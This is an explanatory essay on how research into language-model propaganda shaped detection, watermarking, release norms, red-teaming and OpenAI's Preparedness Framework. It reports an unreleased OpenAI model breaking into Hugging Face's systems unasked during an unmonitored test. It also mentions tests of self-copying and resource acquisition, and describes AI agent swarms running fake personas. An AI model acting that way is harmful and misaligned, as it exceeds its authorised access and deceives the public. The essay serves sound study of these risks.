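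Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it and stop checking. Misuse researchers had mostly overlooked this argument about accidental misinformation. On deliberate disinformation, Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest risk was arguably the creation of false majorities. Their survey exaggerated two of its examples. It said that false majorities had already been created in the net neutrality consultation, although simple search-and-replace programs had produced those comments. It also cited Liam Porr's GPT-3 blog as a demonstration of fake news, but the blog consisted of self-help and productivity advice.

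The two groups knew each other's work. Bender and colleagues cited the Middlebury study of GPT-3 and QAnon, and Weidinger and colleagues cited both Middlebury and CSET. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper under a pseudonym, attended the workshop on influence operations in October 2021.

Later research built on Weidinger's classification of risks in DeepMind's survey. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from many publications, started from a later version of the classification, partly because that version and related papers were among the most cited in its search results. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used the 2021 version to sort the concerns that language researchers raise in their own papers. Many later readers therefore encountered misuse as one of six categories of risk rather than as the main danger.

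### Grover and the argument for releasing generators

In May 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the larger versions of GPT-2, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that developers should share such models to help detect the text they generate. They thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to the problem but disagreed about the solution. They had built Grover, which had the same basic design as GPT-2 and the same maximum size, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news so that it could write an article to fit a given headline, date, author and outlet.

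Online workers rated propaganda articles from real websites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and versions of the same articles written by the language model Grover at 2.42. The largest Grover model cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to obtain the data. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a propagandist could afford to build a similar model, so keeping Grover secret would not make anyone much safer.

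"Defending Against Neural Fake News" reported that Grover, a model that generates news articles, could be trained to tell its own articles from human ones. After training on 5,000 examples of each, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models. If a model is the best detector of its own text, defenders need access to it, and developers who keep their models private leave others less able to detect that text.

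Grover has this advantage because of how such programs choose words. To avoid nonsense, a generator usually picks only from the likeliest words, for example those that together account for 96% of the probability. People sometimes use a word from the remaining 4%. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being among the likely ones, the chance that a 100-word text contains no unlikely word at all is

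0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

A long text with no unlikely words is suspicious. If the propagandist lets the generator use any word, the text drifts further from normal language as it gets longer, which is also a clue. A detector has to identify the words to which that particular generator assigns low probability, and a copy of the generator does this best.

However, the comparison between 92% and 73% overstates Grover's advantage, because its largest version had more than four times as many parameters as any rival detector. A Grover detector of about the same size as the biggest rivals scored 79.5% against the largest generator, while detectors based on GPT-2 and Google's BERT scored 70.1% and 68.0%. More than half of Grover's lead over these two came from its size. The detector and the generator were also two stages of the same training run, and a propagandist's own model would not be so closely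 related to the detector.

In a harder test, the team trained the detector on only 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover, plus articles by a smaller version, and accuracy fell to about 78%. Grover recognised news stories by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, but the Middlebury team found that it missed most of the extremist text written by that team's fine-tuned models.

### OpenAI's two detectors

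Solaiman and colleagues answered that releasing a generator also helps people misuse it, and that no detector is impenetrable. A more damaging result came from a detector OpenAI had built from RoBERTa, a model designed to process text but not to generate it. The detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently outperformed one built from a GPT-2 of the same capacity. This suggests that defenders need many samples of a model's output but not necessarily the model, and a developer can publish samples without giving propagandists a generator.

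The 95% figure came from fairly long texts. Accuracy reached 90% only at about 70 English words, longer than most tweets. Detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from larger ones. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder, since a perfect imitation of human writing would leave nothing in the text to detect.

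*Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020), by other researchers, built directly on Grover's example but considered whole articles with pictures and captions. A detector can check these articles for names that do not match, so a propagandist has more to get right than the prose.

OpenAI tried again in January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, with a public classifier meant to recognise text from many models. In OpenAI's own test, it identified only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, a teacher who ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot, would flag 26 of the chatbot's essays and 81 of the students' own, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

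The 95% and 26% figures measure different things, so the drop between them does not show that detection had become nearly four times as hard. The first is overall accuracy on texts that were half human and half GPT-2, and the second is the share of machine text caught. The later classifier also faced many models instead of one. Still, its failure showed that a good result on a single known model is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on text of unknown origin.

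### Where detection and watermarking stand

Detection has since improved enough to be useful for some purposes, such as NewsGuard's search for machine-written news sites. The software has far more text to analyze on a whole website than in a single comment. Mistakes also do less harm in this work, because a false flag wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, whereas a false accusation of cheating could lose a student their degree.

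Developers can make their models' text more reliably identifiable by adding a watermark. As the program picks each word, it uses a secret key to favour some suitable words slightly over others. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting how often the favoured words occur. Google uses such a system, SynthID, for text from its Gemini models, and described it in *Nature* in 2024. The same year, OpenAI said that it had developed an accurate text watermark but had not released it. It worried that users could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

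The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a way that software can recognise. This should help identify text from companies that obey the law, but it will do little about a propagandist with an open-weight model, who can leave the mark out.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be less useful now than in 2019. Many honest people write with a chatbot's help, so knowing that a machine wrote a post is no longer much evidence that the person behind it is lying.

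### Looking for accounts instead

In 2021 CSET advised defenders to concentrate on the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread propaganda, rather than on who or what wrote it. This advice has held up better than the hope for a general detector of machine-written text. Fake accounts leave traces unrelated to writing style, such as shared internet addresses, follower patterns and posting speed. Posting speed first drew attention to the GPT-3 account on Reddit in 2020.

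CSET deserves little credit for the practice, though, because Solaiman and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft relied heavily on such signals, which the companies had developed against human spammers and propagandists. CSET did give the platforms a good reason to continue. The approach does not catch false authors who send articles to real editors, as the Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in 2026 did, although an editor might catch them by telephoning the author.

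### Release norms after GPT-2

Several organisations thought harder about publication after GPT-2, and in some cases the link is direct. OpenAI worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the software company Salesforce tried a process based on that project when it decided to publish its language model, CTRL. The makers of Grover gave researchers early access and discussed the risks with OpenAI.

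Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes six levels of release, rather than a choice between publishing a model and keeping it secret: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. More open models are easier for outsiders to examine but harder to control.

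Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies with large models, had restricted their language models more often since GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI's example caused this, because companies, including OpenAI, also had commercial reasons to keep expensive models to themselves. Solaiman warned that closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies, whatever the motive for closing them.

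Staged release also turned out to be fragile. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model's files. Someone leaked the files 12 days after the website opened. Researchers disagreed about who was responsible for misuse. In a survey cited by Solaiman, about half of language researchers thought professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

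### Rules for users

By June 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, had agreed on common rules. Their *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) advised every provider to prohibit spam, fraud and astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous views of ordinary people. It suggested enforcing this by limiting how much each customer can generate, filtering content, requiring approval for applications and monitoring for unusual activity.

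The prohibited uses closely match the warnings in the early misuse studies, and CSET's John Bansemer endorsed the principles. But OpenAI had already banned spam and deception on its API, and its staff had dealt with hundreds of abusive users. That experience may have shaped the rules more than any study did.

The principles also included concerns from the rival agenda. Providers were to reduce bias in their training data and treat the people who review a model's output with respect, for example by letting them decline distressing tasks. The survey by Weidinger and colleagues had left out the working conditions of people who label training data. The two agendas were easy to combine, at least in company policy, because both sets of principles were voluntary and quite general.

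### Expert testing before release

There is good evidence that the early studies influenced how OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The company gave early versions to more than 50 outside experts, in fields from disinformation and cybersecurity to chemistry and law, and asked them to look for dangerous behaviour. The GPT-4 system card, which describes the tests, cites CSET's study as evidence that GPT-3 could already do tasks useful for changing the narrative on a subject.

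The experts' findings also resemble CSET's. They judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, but that its invented facts made it less useful where accuracy mattered. OpenAI then trained the released version to refuse harmful requests more often. This was an advance on 2019, when the partners who studied GPT-2 could mainly affect its publication date, because the experts could affect GPT-4's behaviour before the public had it. But the system card gives only examples and judgements, and doesn't measure how much GPT-4 would help a propagandist who already had GPT-3.

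One of the groups that tested GPT-4, now called METR, examined whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside OpenAI, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. OpenAI announced the four organisations in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

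These protocols deal with much the same problem as the 2019 agreement, since outsiders still depend on OpenAI for access. But outside scrutiny has moved a long way from the user towards the model. The 2019 partners studied misuse, readers' reactions, detection and bias, while the 2026 assessors examine whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work.

### Investigators from social media

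By February 2025, OpenAI had teams that wrote its usage policies, monitored how people used its models, acted against offenders and shared what they learned with safety researchers (OpenAI, 2025). The early studies had recommended monitoring, but the teams' methods for investigating misuse came mostly from elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, for example, had spent years at Graphika and then Meta tracing propaganda networks before he joined OpenAI.

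This background has probably made the teams better at recognising organised propaganda. It may also help explain why the published cases often concern foreign governments and rarely involve the medical spam that OpenAI found among GPT-3's users.

### What became of the 2023 proposals

The table compares the main measures that Goldstein and colleagues discussed in January 2023 with what happened.

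| Proposal | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers restrict use more strictly | Major providers ban influence operations and close offenders' accounts | OpenAI had similar rules before 2023 |
| Providers and social media platforms identify AI content together | They exchange information about some operations | Perhaps partly the proposal, which OpenAI staff helped to write |
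| Companies adopt standards that record where content comes from | OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA, which develops such a standard | C2PA began in 2021 |
| Platforms require proof that users are human | Reddit announced checks on some users in 2025 | Reddit acted after the Zurich experiment |
| Public bodies protect themselves against generated comments | The American Medicaid agency added safeguards | The agency was responding to Weiss's trial of 2019 |
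| Governments control access to AI hardware | The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 | Mainly military concerns |
| Developers make models more factual | Most have tried to | Customers want accurate answers |
| Developers spread specially marked training data so that models give themselves away | No leading developer is known to have done so | – |

Almost every adopted measure in the table has a plausible cause other than the report. The report still had some use, because it gave companies and officials a common list of options, but these adoptions are weak evidence that publishing such a list changes what they do. The two clearest responses, by the Medicaid agency and Reddit, followed experiments that had embarrassed them.

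Companies have also made the most progress on measures they could take alone. Goldstein and colleagues had warned that many of their proposals would achieve little unless developers, platforms and governments worked together. A provider can quickly close an account on its own, but a standard for recording where text came from is of little use until most websites and programs support it.

### Persuasion leaves the list

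In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to develop and release. The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and models acting on their own. OpenAI therefore had to rate how persuasive each major model was, and it rated GPT-4o, for example, as a medium risk.

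The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracked persuasion. Its three categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI now tracked a capability only if it could lead to harm that met five criteria:

- plausible, with an identifiable chain of cause and effect
- measurable
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
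- new, in that nobody could have done the same with the tools of 2021
- immediate, or impossible to remedy

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. Severity is a more likely reason than measurability, since researchers had been measuring persuasion for years and no known influence operation that used a language model has come close to causing thousands of deaths. Persuasion may also have failed on novelty, because propaganda is not new and GPT-3's articles had been about as persuasive as existing examples.

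*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would still deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. However, strong persuasive ability no longer triggers a formal duty to put safeguards in place before a model's release.

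Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules, rather than as a core risk. He added that AI's power to persuade in politics was still "a contested issue".

The evidence on influence operations gives some support to OpenAI's decision, although the company did not cite it as its reason. But the company's definition of severe harm would exclude most of what the early researchers worried about, even if their predictions had come true. A campaign that swings a close election might cause no deaths and no damage that could be measured in money. The first very large experiments on persuasion in conversation also came out after the decision.

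The framework still treats persuasion as dangerous when it involves deceiving people to break into a computer system. OpenAI studies whether a model could carry out a long attack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", that is, tricking people into giving access or information.

### Hacking takes priority

Cybersecurity became the most urgent category in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, Astra, was its first to reach the highest risk level in that category. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

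A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited early evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since introduced monitoring that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, though this requires about 20% more computing work.

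Brundage and colleagues had written about automated hacking in 2018, and Weidinger and colleagues had anticipated models that help write malicious code. But OpenAI added the new safeguards in response to its own tests and accident, so they are not good evidence that anyone had acted on those forecasts. The accident also wasn't misuse in the usual sense, since nobody had asked the model to attack Hugging Face.

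The biological category has even less basis in the early studies of language models, which were mostly about text that deceives people. OpenAI's main concern in this category is that a model could help someone with only basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A single successful attempt could kill thousands of people and so could meet the company's definition of severe harm, which propaganda rarely does.

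### Teams of agents

While companies were giving persuasion less weight in their safety rules, some researchers began to worry about a new form of it. In January 2026 Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science*. They defined a swarm as a group of AI agents (programs that can plan and act on their own) that maintain many fake identities over time, coordinate towards a common goal and adapt to how people respond. They thought the greatest danger was that swarms could create a false impression that most people hold a certain view.

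The idea of an AI swarm builds on Weidinger and colleagues' point about false majorities and extends the one-to-one persuasion that Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. It adds coordination without a human manager. At the Internet Research Agency, supervisors told the writers what to post. A swarm could divide up the work itself, test different messages and drop the ones that failed.

For *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, researchers at the University of Southern California filled a simulated social network with AI agents and gave some of them a campaign to promote. Telling these agents which others shared their goal made them coordinate almost as well as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy. The ordinary users in the simulation were also AI agents, so the study doesn't show whether people would believe them.

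The closest real case so far is the commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which used Claude to direct its fake personas. Schroeder and colleagues recommended that platforms look for suspiciously coordinated accounts, which is similar to CSET's 2021 advice. This advice may be harder to follow when agents keep different hours, write differently and sometimes disagree with each other.

Nobody has tested a full swarm on real users. After the reaction to the Zurich experiment on Reddit, an ethics committee seems unlikely to approve such a test on people who have not agreed to it.
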